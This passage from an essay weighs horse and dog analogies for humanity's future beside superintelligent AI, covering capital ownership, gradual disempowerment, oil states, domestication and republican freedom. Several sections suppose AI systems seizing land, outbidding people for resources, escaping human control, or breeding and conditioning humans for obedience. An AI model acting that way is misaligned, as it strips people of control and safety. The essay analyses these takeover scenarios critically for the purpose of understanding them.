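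Christiano applies the same idea to AI workers in *Machine intelligence and capital*. Someone who owns 1% of the world's resources would own about 1% of its machine intelligences, and would collect about 1% of what all labour earns. Horses owned no capital, so they had no such income when tractors replaced them.

How much would a person need? Someone who spends $15,000 a year can live indefinitely on $300,000 invested at 5% after inflation. If the cost of living rises faster than general inflation, the savings have to grow too:

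savings needed = yearly cost ÷ (real return − yearly real growth in the cost)

| Real return | Real growth in the cost of living | Savings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | $300,000 |
| 10% | 0% | $150,000 |
| 5% | 2% | $500,000 |
| 5% | 5% or more | No fixed sum lasts for ever |

Most people have much less than $300,000. The median American family had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. At a 5% return, that would bring in $9,650 a year for the whole family. Much of that wealth is often the family's house, which saves rent but doesn't provide money for food. The median family that rented had about $10,000, which would bring in $500 a year. The mean was far higher, about $1.06 million per family, enough to support three people with some left over. So the country has enough wealth for everyone to live on, but more than half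 of its families would need transfers from the rest.

Bostrom expects explosive growth to turn even small savings, including stakes in funded pension schemes, into fortunes. That would help a lot of people, but he also notes that 30% of people in Denmark and Sweden report negative wealth, and high returns don't help people who have nothing invested.

Horses became fewer because their owners stopped breeding them. People control their own reproduction, but they might have so many children that each inherits too little. If three children divide the $300,000, each has an income of $5,000 a year. Bostrom imagines a future in which most people are "idle rentiers", scraping by on savings or state subsidies. In *Superintelligence 18*, Katja Grace thinks this is not especially likely. She expects people with some investments to do quite well, if they don't lose too much of their property to theft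 or clever manoeuvring.

### A shrinking share of a growing economy

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that humans could own everything at the start and still lose power, even if the transition to advanced AI is peaceful. Its example is the landed aristocracy, which owned almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution. The new fortunes then came from factories and railways, many of which were built by other people.

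Suppose people start with 90% of the world's wealth and AI systems hold 10%. All wealth earns 10% a year. People spend half of their return, while the AI systems reinvest all of theirs. After about 47 years the AI systems own more than people do, and after a century people own 8%. Yet people are then about 130 times as rich as when they started, so they could still live comfortably, as many aristocrats did long after their families had stopped running the country.

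In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this relative disempowerment. People keep or even gain purchasing power but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues share Barnett's worry that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, and add that firms might stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. Food could become too expensive even if entertainment were almost free. Absolute disempowerment matches the last row of the table, where upkeep rises at least as fast as savings can grow.

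A person who owned farmland would be fairly safe from rising food prices and might gain from them, but a tenant with shares in a software company could be hurt. Voters could protect the tenant by taxing the landowner or setting land aside for food, as long as the government still answered to them.

### Whether states would still need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would. They distinguish explicit control over a state, such as voting, from the implicit control that people have because the state needs them. Their argument runs as follows:

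1. States have relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A government that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.
2. AI could supply the labour, the revenue and eventually the security.
3. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.
4. Companies that profited from AI would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people and become richer still.

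This could happen without any AI plotting against anyone. Officials and managers can each make a sensible decision to use a cheaper or better system, and those who refuse may lose out to rivals. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes of the past needed people, so they tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs, a limit that AI could remove.

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), makes a similar argument with a simpler mechanism. It starts from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government funded by oil does not need healthy, educated taxpayers. Drago and Laine argue that AI could take the place of oil, and that powerful companies as well as governments would then lose their reason to invest in ordinary people. Laine's earlier post, *By default capital will matter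 more than ever after AGI*, warns that AI able to replace most human labour would give the powerful less reason to care about humans.

I think both arguments are convincing about incentives, but they don't show how quickly a state would act on the new incentives or whether old commitments would hold it back. We have some evidence on both questions from people who already do no paid work and from governments that already have another source of money.

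### Pensioners

Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom will never do paid work again, which would be hard to explain if states supported only the people they could use. Pensioners vote, and younger voters have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. Many people also think pensioners have earned their pensions by working earlier.

People of working age without jobs are often treated more harshly than retirees. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, write that American lawmakers routinely treat them as less legitimate claimants and impose punitive restrictions on them. Neither a retired clerk nor an unemployed one is currently of use to an employer, so current economic use can't explain the difference. Voters' views about what each deserves probably explain more of it.

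Pensioners still receive support after they stop working, which counts against the simplest form of the horse comparison, in which support stops when the work does. It is weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because pensioners live in countries full of workers. Workers pay much of the tax that funds pensions, and they can strike or vote a government out if it breaks its promises. If nobody worked, pensioners would lose those allies. The idea that people earn their pensions by working might also fade after a generation without jobs.

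### Oil states

Norway is the best case for the optimists. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it saves its oil revenue in a public fund. In 2025 the fund was worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The government generally aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or a little over $10,000 a person. Norwegians are therefore in a fairly similar position to the person living off $300,000 in savings, except that the state owns the savings and voters decide what to do with the income.

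Equatorial Guinea had no such institutions when its oil boom began in the 1990s. Its president, who had taken power in a coup in 1979, remained in office. Average income rose enormously, but most people remained poor.

Kuwait falls between them. Its citizens receive free healthcare and a good chance of a government job, but in 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. The benefits continued, so people can evidently keep a comfortable income after losing much of their political power, though they then depend on the ruler's goodwill. Whether such a life is good enough is a question for the dog comparison.

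These countries suggest that revenue that doesn't depend on citizens makes neglect possible but not inevitable. Institutions that exist before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. Most democracies would enter an age of AI more like Norway than like Equatorial Guinea, which counts against the more pessimistic readers of Drago and Laine.

But all three countries still need people. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay taxes. Equatorial Guinea's president needs soldiers who will follow his orders, and Kuwait relies on foreign workers, who outnumber its citizens. A government with machines to do the work and guard its rulers would depend on people less than any of these governments do. Norway is evidence that good institutions can survive oil wealth, but surviving the end of all human work would be much harder.

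*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A financial crash, a war or a voters' revolt could interrupt either trend. If the interruption came while governments still needed workers and soldiers, people could use that leverage to secure rights or property that would be much harder to win later.

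### Keeping a democracy without wages

Autor and Thompson are more worried about politics than about scarcity. About 60% of the value that industrialised economies produce goes to labour. Because most adults can sell their work, the labour market spreads income widely without anyone having to vote for it. It also lets people present themselves as contributors when they ask the state for something. Autor and Thompson write that a democracy in which most citizens looked like claimants "might not survive for long as a democracy". They think the trouble could start well before human work lost all its value, if labour's share of income fell steeply within a decade or two.

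They therefore prefer universal basic capital to universal basic income. With a basic income, the government taxes owners and pays everyone a regular sum, so each year's payment depends on continuing political support. With basic capital, everyone receives a stake in productive assets at birth and lives partly on the dividends.

To have $300,000 at the age of 18, a child would need about $125,000 at birth, invested at 5% after inflation. The United States has around 3.6 million births a year, so giving every newborn that amount would cost about $450 billion annually. The policy would also do nothing for people who were already adults when it started, and they would be the first to lose their jobs.

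A government could still tax the dividends away or confiscate the shares. But taking property from millions of people is usually harder than failing to renew a payment, and owners have a reason to defend each other's rights. Universal basic capital would give people a claim that did not depend on their work, and they would get it while they still had enough political power to do so. The claim would help against an AI more powerful than humans only if the AI respected it.

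### From horses to human extinction

Matthew Lowenstein, a historian of modern China at the Hoover Institution, uses the horse to argue that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In a working paper and an interview about it, he says that for about 6,000 years, demand for horses grew as human ability grew. For the first three or four thousand years, people used horses mainly in war. Between about the year 1000 and the Industrial Revolution, horses became farmers' main draught animal. Demand kept growing until about 1920, despite predictions that canals, railways or bicycles would make horses obsolete.

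Lowenstein attributes the collapse to opportunity cost, meaning what owners could otherwise have done with the same resources. People liked horses, but not enough to keep using huge areas of land to grow their feed. An AI with its own goals would face the same pressure to use the resources people live on, even if it bore them no ill will. Lowenstein argues that neither trade nor competition between AIs would be likely to save us, and recommends dramatically slowing or halting the development of sophisticated AI systems.

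His history is a good answer to anyone who thinks that past benefits from technology guarantee future ones. It does not show that humans would go extinct, because people own land and horses did not. A farmer who switched a hayfield to wheat took nothing that belonged to the horse. An AI that wanted a wheat field for a data centre would have to buy it or seize it. If it bought the field, the seller would have money to live on, although enough such sales could make food too expensive for everyone else. If it seized the field, it would be acting like the builder who clears an anthill, and it would do so because it was powerful and indifferent to people. The loss of any need for human labour would matter mostly because it removed a reason to leave people alone.

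Lowenstein's conclusion is therefore much stronger if we assume that the AI has the upper hand, as in all three animal comparisons. Property then protects people only if the AI has some reason to respect it. Guive Assadi proposes one in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He argues that even if people lived entirely on income from their property and no AI wanted to hire them, AI systems would still leave that property alone, because taking it might damage the capital markets they rely on themselves.

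Property rights could protect humans if AI systems owned property separately and each feared being the next to lose it. But people have often robbed one group while protecting everyone else's property. The removal of the Cherokee in 1838 did not make American settlers afraid for their own farms, and many of them wanted the Cherokee's land. AI systems might similarly protect their own property but not ours, and a single system that controlled everything would not need a capital market.

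## Dogs: survival by being chosen and bred

There are hundreds of millions of dogs, though they own no property, cannot vote, and mostly no longer work. They live on what people give them or leave lying about. Several well-known scientists and engineers have suggested that people might one day live beside machines on similar terms.

### Where the pet scenario comes from

The best-known remark comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, whom Darrach (1970) interviewed for a *Life* magazine article about a robot called Shaky. Minsky worried that if computers ran a country's economy or its nuclear defences, people might never get control back. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." He meant this as a warning, and in the same article he complained that he had repeatedly told the Pentagon how dangerous the research was becoming.

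The quotation may not be exact. Darrach also quotes Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and Minsky later said he had been misquoted on that prediction. Minsky also liked to shock people. John Horgan, in *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, recalls a former associate's plea not to take advantage of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances".

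Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was much more cheerful. In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, Liversidge (1987) asked him whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily, and that he could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Earlier in the interview, Liversidge asked whether strong chess computers depressed him, and Shannon said he was rooting for the machines. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* combines the two answers into one sentence and presents it as a warning, though Shannon gave no sign of meaning it that way. A profile in Scientific American reports that he doubted machines would take over.

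Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak became more hopeful about AI within a few months. In March 2015 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that computers would take over, and wondered whether people would become gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. In June he told an audience in Texas that life as a family pet would be pleasant, and that he had started feeding his own dog steak to set the machines a good example. He was joking, but he also seems to have been sincerely hopeful.

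Elon Musk used the same image in 2015 on the radio programme *StarTalk*, joking that we would be like a pet Labrador if we were lucky, though the prospect worried him. A year later he said he didn't love the idea of being a house cat, and proposed connecting human brains to computers so that people could keep up with AI.

Only Wozniak gave much of a reason for machines to keep us. He thought they would be smart enough to see that nature had to be preserved, and people are part of nature. But that is a reason to protect people the way we protect wildlife, which is very different from keeping them as pets.

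### How wolves became dogs

Dogs descend from grey wolves. Most genetic studies put the split between the ancestors of dogs and those of living wolves at 20,000 to 40,000 years ago, though the two lines could have separated well before anyone kept a dog. A jaw from a grave at Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany, among the oldest remains that researchers widely accept as a dog's, is a little over 14,000 years old, which makes dogs older than farming.

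Researchers disagree about how dog domestication began. In one account, popularised by the biologists Raymond and Lorna Coppinger, wolves came to human camps to eat scraps. Wolves that ran away whenever a person appeared got less food than those that stayed, so the calmer wolves raised more pups, without anyone planning it. The main difficulty with this account is that Ice Age hunters moved often and probably left no rubbish heaps large enough for wolves to live on.

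In the other account, people took wolf pups from dens and raised them, as many hunting peoples have done with young animals. Most would have become hard to live with as adults, and people would have killed them or driven them off. The few that stayed would have bred near the camp. Critics doubt that enough tame wolves would have stayed, or that people could have stopped them from mating with wild ones.

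People may have given up very little food by feeding wolves. In 2021 Maria Lahtinen and colleagues pointed out that people can't live mainly on lean meat, because the human liver can process only so much protein. In an Ice Age winter, when game animals had little fat, hunters could have had more lean meat than they could eat, leaving some for wolves.

In both accounts, wolves that tolerated people left more descendants, but only the second requires people to choose which animals to keep. If the first is right, a species can start to change just because its more tolerant members do better near a more powerful species. Similarly, people who got on well with AI systems might do better than people who didn't, long before any AI system began selecting which humans reproduce.

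### The Russian fox experiment

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to repeat the process with silver foxes at an institute in Novosibirsk. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described the method in 1999.

An experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. Foxes that fled or bit went into the lowest class, and those that wagged their tails and whined for attention went into the highest. Usually no more than 4% or 5% of males and about 20% of females became parents. The staff did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding rather than upbringing.

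By the tenth generation, 18% of pups belonged to an "elite" class that was eager for human contact. The share was 35% by the twentieth generation and 70% to 80% when Trut was writing, after 30 to 35 generations.

The standard formula for selective breeding shows why the foxes changed so quickly:

change per generation = *h*² × *S*

*S* is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their generation, so breeding from only the best few per cent makes it large. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. Trut put the heritability of the foxes' response to people at about 35%. If the chosen parents score 2 points above average on a friendliness scale, their pups will average 0.7 points higher than the previous generation, and ten generations at that rate add 7 points.

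Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, and many writers concluded that selecting for tameness alone produces the typical look of a domestic animal. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this conclusion. They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, and found that spotted coats and some other traits existed there decades before Belyaev began. The Novosibirsk group rejected the comparison.

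Lord and colleagues' criticism seriously weakens the claim about ears and tails. It weakens the claim about behaviour much less, because the friendly foxes became far friendlier than their farm-bred ancestors. But the founders came from stock that had already lived in cages for about half a century when the experiment began in 1959, so the experiment doesn't show how long it would take to tame the descendants of wild foxes.

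Breeding humans the same way would be slow, since ten generations take well over 250 years. If only a fifth of women had children, each of them would need to have ten to keep the population steady, which is much harder for a woman than for a fox. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum post on AI breeding people, notes that a superintelligence could avoid these limits with gene editing and artificial wombs. The post suggests that such an AI might select for obedience, a calm temper, specialised kinds of intelligence, or bodies that need less food. One reader replied that the AI could get much of this faster by conditioning people through rewards and punishments. But that would be taming rather than breeding, and the AI would have to start again with each child.

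### Many dogs and few wolves

People keep an estimated 470 to 522 million dogs as pets, according to a book review in the Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper. That figure leaves out a great many street and village dogs. The usual estimate for grey wolves is 200,000 to 250,000, so there are roughly 2,000 pet dogs for every wolf.

Wolves once lived across most of the northern hemisphere and have lost about a third of that range. People shot, trapped and poisoned them because they ate livestock and because farms replaced the forests where they hunted. Dogs didn't cause this decline. Wolves became rare for the reasons in the sparing rule: they were a burden to their neighbours, who gave the wolves' interests little weight. Similarly, an AI that bred a more convenient kind of human would not thereby harm the rest of us, but we would be in danger if we were also a burden to it.

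The changed descendants suffered too, and the English bulldog is a clearer example than most. Its ancestors fought bulls for sport. After Parliament banned bull-baiting in 1835, breeders turned the bulldog into a companion and show dog with a flatter face, heavier skin folds and a larger head. They made these changes because they liked the way it looked, not out of cruelty.

In 2022 Dan O'Neill and colleagues at the Royal Veterinary College compared the veterinary records of 2,662 English bulldogs in Britain with those of about 22,000 other dogs. The bulldogs had twice the odds of having at least one disorder in a year, 38 times the odds of infected skin folds, and 19 times the odds of the breathing disorder that comes with a short skull. Fewer than 10% of the bulldogs were over eight years old, compared with 25% of the other dogs. An earlier British survey found that vets delivered 86% of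 bulldog litters by caesarean section, largely because the pups' heads are too big for the mother's pelvis. The breed would probably die out within a generation or two without people.

### What the pet scenario requires

The dog comparison can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. The keeper wants something that the creature provides.
2. Keeping the creature satisfies that want better, after costs, than making a substitute.
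3. The keeper controls which of the creatures breed.

The first two premises lead to the conclusion that the creature's line survives. With the third, it also changes to suit the keeper.

We can test the second premise on the turnspit, a small, long-bodied dog. For about three centuries, British cooks used turnspits to turn roasting meat by running inside a wheel. Mechanical jacks then became cheap, and by about 1900 the turnspit had disappeared. Machines replaced plough horses in the same way, on a larger scale. The bulldog lost its job too, but by then people wanted bulldogs for their own sake, as they now want horses for riding.

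Street dogs are a good test of the third premise. They choose their own mates, feed themselves on rubbish and handouts, and do well in cities worldwide. They are mostly medium-sized, short-haired and healthy in the ways that bulldogs aren't. So dogs don't need a keeper to control their breeding in order to survive, though such control produced the differences between bulldogs and street dogs.

Between AI and people, the second premise is the most doubtful.

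### A made-to-order substitute

Yudkowsky and Soares attack the first two premises in the online supplement to chapter 5 of their 2025 book. One of the central points of *Its Favorite Things*, the page that introduces it, is that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. The supplement applies this to the hope that an AI would keep us because we are interesting. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, the argument has three stages:

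1. An AI probably wouldn't want fascination at all. Just as a chess program needs no emotion to win, an AI could learn about the world without anything resembling curiosity.
2. If it did want fascinating things, it could make better ones. The matter and energy that people use could go into other minds, designed to be more interesting than we are.
3. If it found something like humans more fascinating than anything else, the result would probably be horrible, as in their examples of slight care gone wrong.

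The history of dogs fits the second stage uncomfortably well. Ice Age hunters may have wanted a guard, a hunting partner or just company, and wolves were not very good at any of these. The hunters couldn't design a better animal from nothing, so they and their descendants slowly bred wolves into a substitute, which is in a sense what a dog is. A superintelligence would not face that limit. If it did start from people, and was skilled enough at breeding them, it might change them so much that keeping them and replacing them meant nearly the same thing.

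The substitute also doesn't have to be as good as the original. Suppose a dog's company is worth $5,000 a year to its owner and the dog costs $2,000 a year to keep, which leaves the owner $3,000 ahead. A robot dog whose company is worth only $3,500 a year but costs $300 a year leaves the owner $3,200 ahead, so it is the better buy. These figures are invented, but people do think this way. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), which defends real dogs, quotes people who would like a robot because it wouldn't need feeding or exercise, or because they never want to grieve for a dog again.

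Robots have so far replaced very few dogs. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, since today's robot dogs are poor imitations and their makers are far from able to build a better dog. But it does show that a substitute has to beat the original at everything the keeper cares about, which may include something no copy can have.

### Wanting this one and no other

A widow would not swap her wedding ring for a finer one, because she values that particular ring, whether or not better ones exist. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people rightly value some existing things in this way, and would be wrong to give them up merely because something more valuable could replace them.

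People also preserve animals partly for their history. British enthusiasts founded the Rare Breeds Survival Trust in 1973 to save old breeds of sheep, cattle and pigs that modern breeds outperform. Owners can even value machines this way. According to the University of Adelaide's *Are robot dogs fetching?* (2023), Sony never meant its robot dog AIBO to replace real dogs, but when the company stopped making it, owners kept theirs running with parts from other AIBOs and mourned them when they broke.

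If an AI valued humanity in this way, the substitute objection would fail, because the AI would not accept more fascinating minds as a replacement, just as the widow would not accept a better ring. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, has proposed something similar. Piotrowska (2025), in *On Geoffrey Hinton, Donna Haraway's Dog, and the Future of AI*, quotes him as saying that we might be able to give AI "something like a maternal instinct". Parents want their own child to do well, and would not trade the child for a cleverer one.

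An AI might come to value humans in particular because it would learn from human writing, which is full of people who love particular people, places and things, and which treats human beings as mattering more than almost anything else. As with Christiano's case for slight care, this makes some attachment to humans more likely than it would be in a mind picked at random. But a system can learn to describe an attachment without having it, and nobody has shown how to train an attachment that would last once the AI was more powerful than humans. In the remarks quoted, Hinton expressed a hope but did not say how to achieve it.

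Historical value is a weaker protection than parental love, because a record may serve just as well as the living thing. Most museum visitors are content to see the bones of a dodo. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its own past might preserve our brains or store a digital description of our bodies. The most plausible survival story they can think of is that distant aliens buy a copy of these records and run the people in them for their own purposes.

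An AI might also think a small sample of humans was enough. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, a forum post that tries to answer the arguments for preserving humanity, accepts some of them as good reasons to keep some humans, but nowhere near the present number. A reserve of 10,000 people would keep the species alive but have room for only about one in 800,000 of the people now living.

### How the wolf has fared in reserves

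Wolves are a fair test of these replies, because people preserve them as they are and don't breed them to be friendlier. Rangers had killed the last wolves in Yellowstone National Park by 1926. In 1995 and 1996 biologists brought in 31 wolves from Canada, partly to restore the park to its earlier condition and partly because there were too many elk. About a hundred wolves now live in the park, which covers 9,000 square kilometres.

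This supports the optimists up to a point. The people who wanted wolves back did not see dogs as a substitute, and they accepted some drawbacks to get wolves. They are a good example of Wozniak's idea that a clever species would want to preserve nature.

But the timing should worry anyone who hopes for the same treatment. People wiped out the wolves and recognized the loss only decades later. They could bring wolves back only because Canada still had some. If an AI wiped out humanity and later changed its mind, it would have to rebuild us from records, which wouldn't help the people it had killed.

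Protection also tends to stop at a reserve's boundary. In the winter of 2021–22, hunters legally shot or trapped 25 Yellowstone wolves, mostly after the animals had crossed the park's northern edge. In Germany, wolves returned from Poland without a reserve once the law protected them, and the country now has more than 200 packs. Europeans still cared about wolves, but as the packs spread they killed more sheep, farmers objected, and in 2025 the European Union lowered the wolf's legal protection.

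Very small populations need help as well as land. On Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, only two wolves were left by 2016, and they were closely related. The National Park Service later moved in 19 more. People in an isolated human reserve might likewise have to let their keeper decide who joined them and perhaps who had children with whom. Even people kept because they were unaltered would then be managed to some extent.

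The history of wolves suggests that a keeper who values a species for its own sake will preserve some of its members where land is cheap and they cause little trouble. But humans currently occupy the best land on the planet and could cause an AI a good deal of trouble.

### AI as the dog

Some writers reverse the roles, so that AI is the animal and people are the breeders. Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023) observes that dogs got people to spend a great deal on them by becoming likeable, and treats them as a model for how a capable AI might live with us. daveshap, in *The "Domestication Hypothesis" of Artificial Intelligence*, compares an untrained language model to a wolf and its later training to domestication. He argues that users drop annoying models and keep helpful ones, so AI will be thoroughly tame before it is strong enough to escape control. This argument is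 about whether AI will ever be able to overpower us while having aims that conflict with ours, whereas the pet scenario starts after that has happened. The argument also assumes that the breeder stays in charge throughout. People could get rid of any dog that bit them, and they never had to breed one that was smarter than they were and knew what they were selecting for.

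## Dogs: whether a kept life would be a good one

In his 1863 letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), Butler wrote that people would probably be better off as domestic animals under the machines' rule than in their present wild state. He argued that we treat our horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly on the whole, and that our lives depend on theirs. The machines would depend on us to build, feed and repair them, so he thought it reasonable to expect kindness from them too.

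He addressed slaughter by claiming that meat-eating had added far more to animals' happiness than it had taken away, presumably because farmers raise animals that would otherwise never have lived. He also pointed out that machines can't eat people. But he left out culling, although he kept sheep in New Zealand and had written six months earlier that careful culling improves a flock. A machine that depended on good mechanics could have the same reason to get rid of bad ones.

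It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. He ends the letter by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, they are already slaves and have accepted it. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a fictional book about machines includes almost the same case for domestication, but its writer attributes the case to other people and calls the future they accept dishonourable. The writer doesn't claim that domesticated people would be miserable, so describing how comfortable they would be does not answer his objection.

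Butler's reason for expecting kindness, that machines would need us, is also temporary. He admitted that the need would last only until they could reproduce by themselves, and a superintelligence with its own factories could do so. Suppose, then, that the AI is simply kind, as most dog owners are.

### A kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that kindness would not be enough. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's premises one by one. In slightly simpler form, they are:

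1. We should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere in our choices as it pleases dominates us, even if it never does so.
4. A friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere in our choices as it pleased.

It follows that we should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The second and third premises come from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome. Its standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a group of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, these slaves have a good deal of it. Republicans think they have none, because the law would let the master start whipping them tomorrow for no reason. Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of this view, compares them to a horse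 whose rider has let go of the reins, and which goes where it likes only as long as the rider allows. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

Pettit (2026) argues in *Domination and Subordination* that you interfere with somebody's choice if you remove an option, attach a penalty to it, mislead them about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. An employer who could sack staff for their political opinions dominates them in that respect, even if he lets them say what they like at election time. In his view, to be a free person you need security in the choices that matter most in your society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. You need enough security to look other people in the eye with no good reason to fear or defer to them, though it does not have to be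 absolute.

*Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a master can control a slave without using his power, because a slave who expects the master to step in will probably do what the master wants anyway. People living beside a superintelligence might similarly give up a line of research, or stop telling a certain kind of joke, because they suspected that it disapproved. This kind of control explains a lot of what is bad about domination, but not everything republicans claim. If the AI were so reliably kind that nobody thought about how it might react, people would stop adjusting their behaviour, but republicans would still call them unfree.

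The fourth premise needs little defence here, since the dog comparison assumes that the AI has the upper hand. But granting it makes Sparrow's conclusion very broad. Under his third premise, a superintelligence that moved to another star and left us alone for ever would still dominate us, because it could come back at any time. His argument is therefore a reason not to build a superintelligence, which is how he uses it. It helps much less in comparing the futures that could follow once one exists, because people would be dominated in all of them, though some would be far better to live in than others.

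### Exchanging freedom for safety

Someone who thinks only welfare matters would judge a kept life by how well it went. Kuwaitis, for example, lost their parliament in 2024 but could still afford food. Humans kept by AI might have no wars, cancer or rent, whereas free people have often gone to war.

The strength of this case depends on how reliable the keeper is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a free humanity has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, and that a keeper has a 0.01% chance each year of destroying the people it keeps. If these risks stay constant, a free humanity lasts 1,000 years on average and a kept one lasts 10,000. With equal populations, the kept future contains more welfare if a year of kept life is worth more than a tenth of a year of free life. But if the keeper's yearly chance is 1%, kept humanity lasts only 100 years on average, and its future contains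 less welfare even if each kept year is as good as a free one.

Even a person who puts no value on freedom for its own sake has a reason to worry about domination. A slave owner's kindness could end with a debt, a death or a change of mood, and the slaves could do nothing about it. In *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, Healey and Pepper (2025) make a similar complaint on behalf of pets, arguing that making animals depend so heavily on us exposes them to serious and unnecessary risks.

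Healey and Pepper argue that even a pet with a good owner has grounds for complaint. The owner decides when a dog goes out, whether it has puppies, whether it sees a vet and, often, when it dies. The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane thinks animals have no interest in ultimate control over their lives for its own sake, because they can't form a plan of life and revise it. Healey and Pepper reply that control over your own body and surroundings is part of a good life for any creature that acts on its preferences. They borrow an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who notes that adults are entitled to decide whether to eat a third chocolate bar, even though the choice is not part of any deep plan and may be unwise.

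Whichever side is right, a kept life would be worse for people than for dogs. If Cochrane is right, dogs can have excellent lives under somebody else's control because they don't plan their own. People do plan theirs, so this reasoning doesn't extend to them. If Healey and Pepper are right, even a well-kept dog's life is less good than it looks.

A kept life might still be a good one. Someone who counts control as one part of welfare could accept less of it in return for a much longer and healthier life. The AI might also let people run most of their own affairs, whereas an owner can't give that freedom to a dog in a city flat.

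### Parents, states and fixed rules

Most people grow up under somebody else's power and do not think it wronged them. Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, though as little as possible. Ending this domination entirely would mean removing parents' ability to misuse their power, and she thinks children would then lose care and intimacy that matter more.

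But parents are supposed to work towards the day when their children don't need them. Healey and Pepper think this makes parenting fundamentally different from keeping a pet, because the owner never expects the dog to leave home. An AI that kept people dependent for ever, instead of teaching them to live without it, would be acting like a dog owner rather than a parent. Luck himself accepts that adults lack the vulnerabilities that can justify power over children.

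Healey and Pepper also deny that keepers can justify their power by citing a dependence they are to blame for creating. In their example, Anna pushes a child into a pond because she enjoys giving orders, and only she knows how to direct the rescue. The bystanders ought to obey her because the child would otherwise drown, but she has no right to that authority. An AI that took over the farms and then defended its power by saying that people needed it for food would be in Anna's position. The case would be less clear if people had handed over the farms willingly, although their grandchildren would not have agreed to this.

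States also have far more power than any of their citizens. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), which includes a benevolent dictator among the possible outcomes, notes that every form of government limits freedom. Republicans can accept this, because they object only to power that the people under it can't control. Sparrow thinks that citizens' ability to overthrow a government is the final check on it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the example of an independent central bank, which legislators can monitor and whose mandate they can change. If an institution dominates people, they can reform it or replace its officials. Such reforms wouldn't help if a superintelligence dominated people because it was so much more capable than they were, since a law allowing them to overrule it would do little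 if they couldn't do so in practice.

The comparison with states still shows how much domination people already live with. Citizens of a small country next to a nuclear power can't vote out their neighbor's government or win a war against it. They still have good lives, partly because invading them would be expensive and other countries would object. A superintelligence might face neither deterrent, but their situation suggests that domination comes in degrees, some of them tolerable.

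A third possibility is an AI bound by rules it could not change. Sparrow accepts that people could stay free beside a superintelligence that could not act against their interests, but he doubts that anyone could build one. He also wonders whether a system that could not want certain things would be a genuine agent. Luck answers the second doubt well. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less capable of acting for themselves.

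If someone did manage to build such an AI, the remaining problem would be who could change its rules. If people could, they would keep some control over it, so the AI would not be fully in charge. If nobody could, later generations would live under a fixed idea of their interests, written by people who might have misunderstood them. Luck adds that we should not want an AI that can never act against our interests. He imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries, where an AI that could stop this would be better than one that had to let it happen.

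### Luck's reply about God

Luck's main reply is that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could interfere in our choices whenever he liked, and we could not overthrow him. If Sparrow is right, we should therefore hope that God does not exist. Anyone who would like God to exist has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

Luck suggests rejecting the first. Perhaps we should want only as much freedom as would still let a good agent step in for the right reasons, which he calls optimal freedom.

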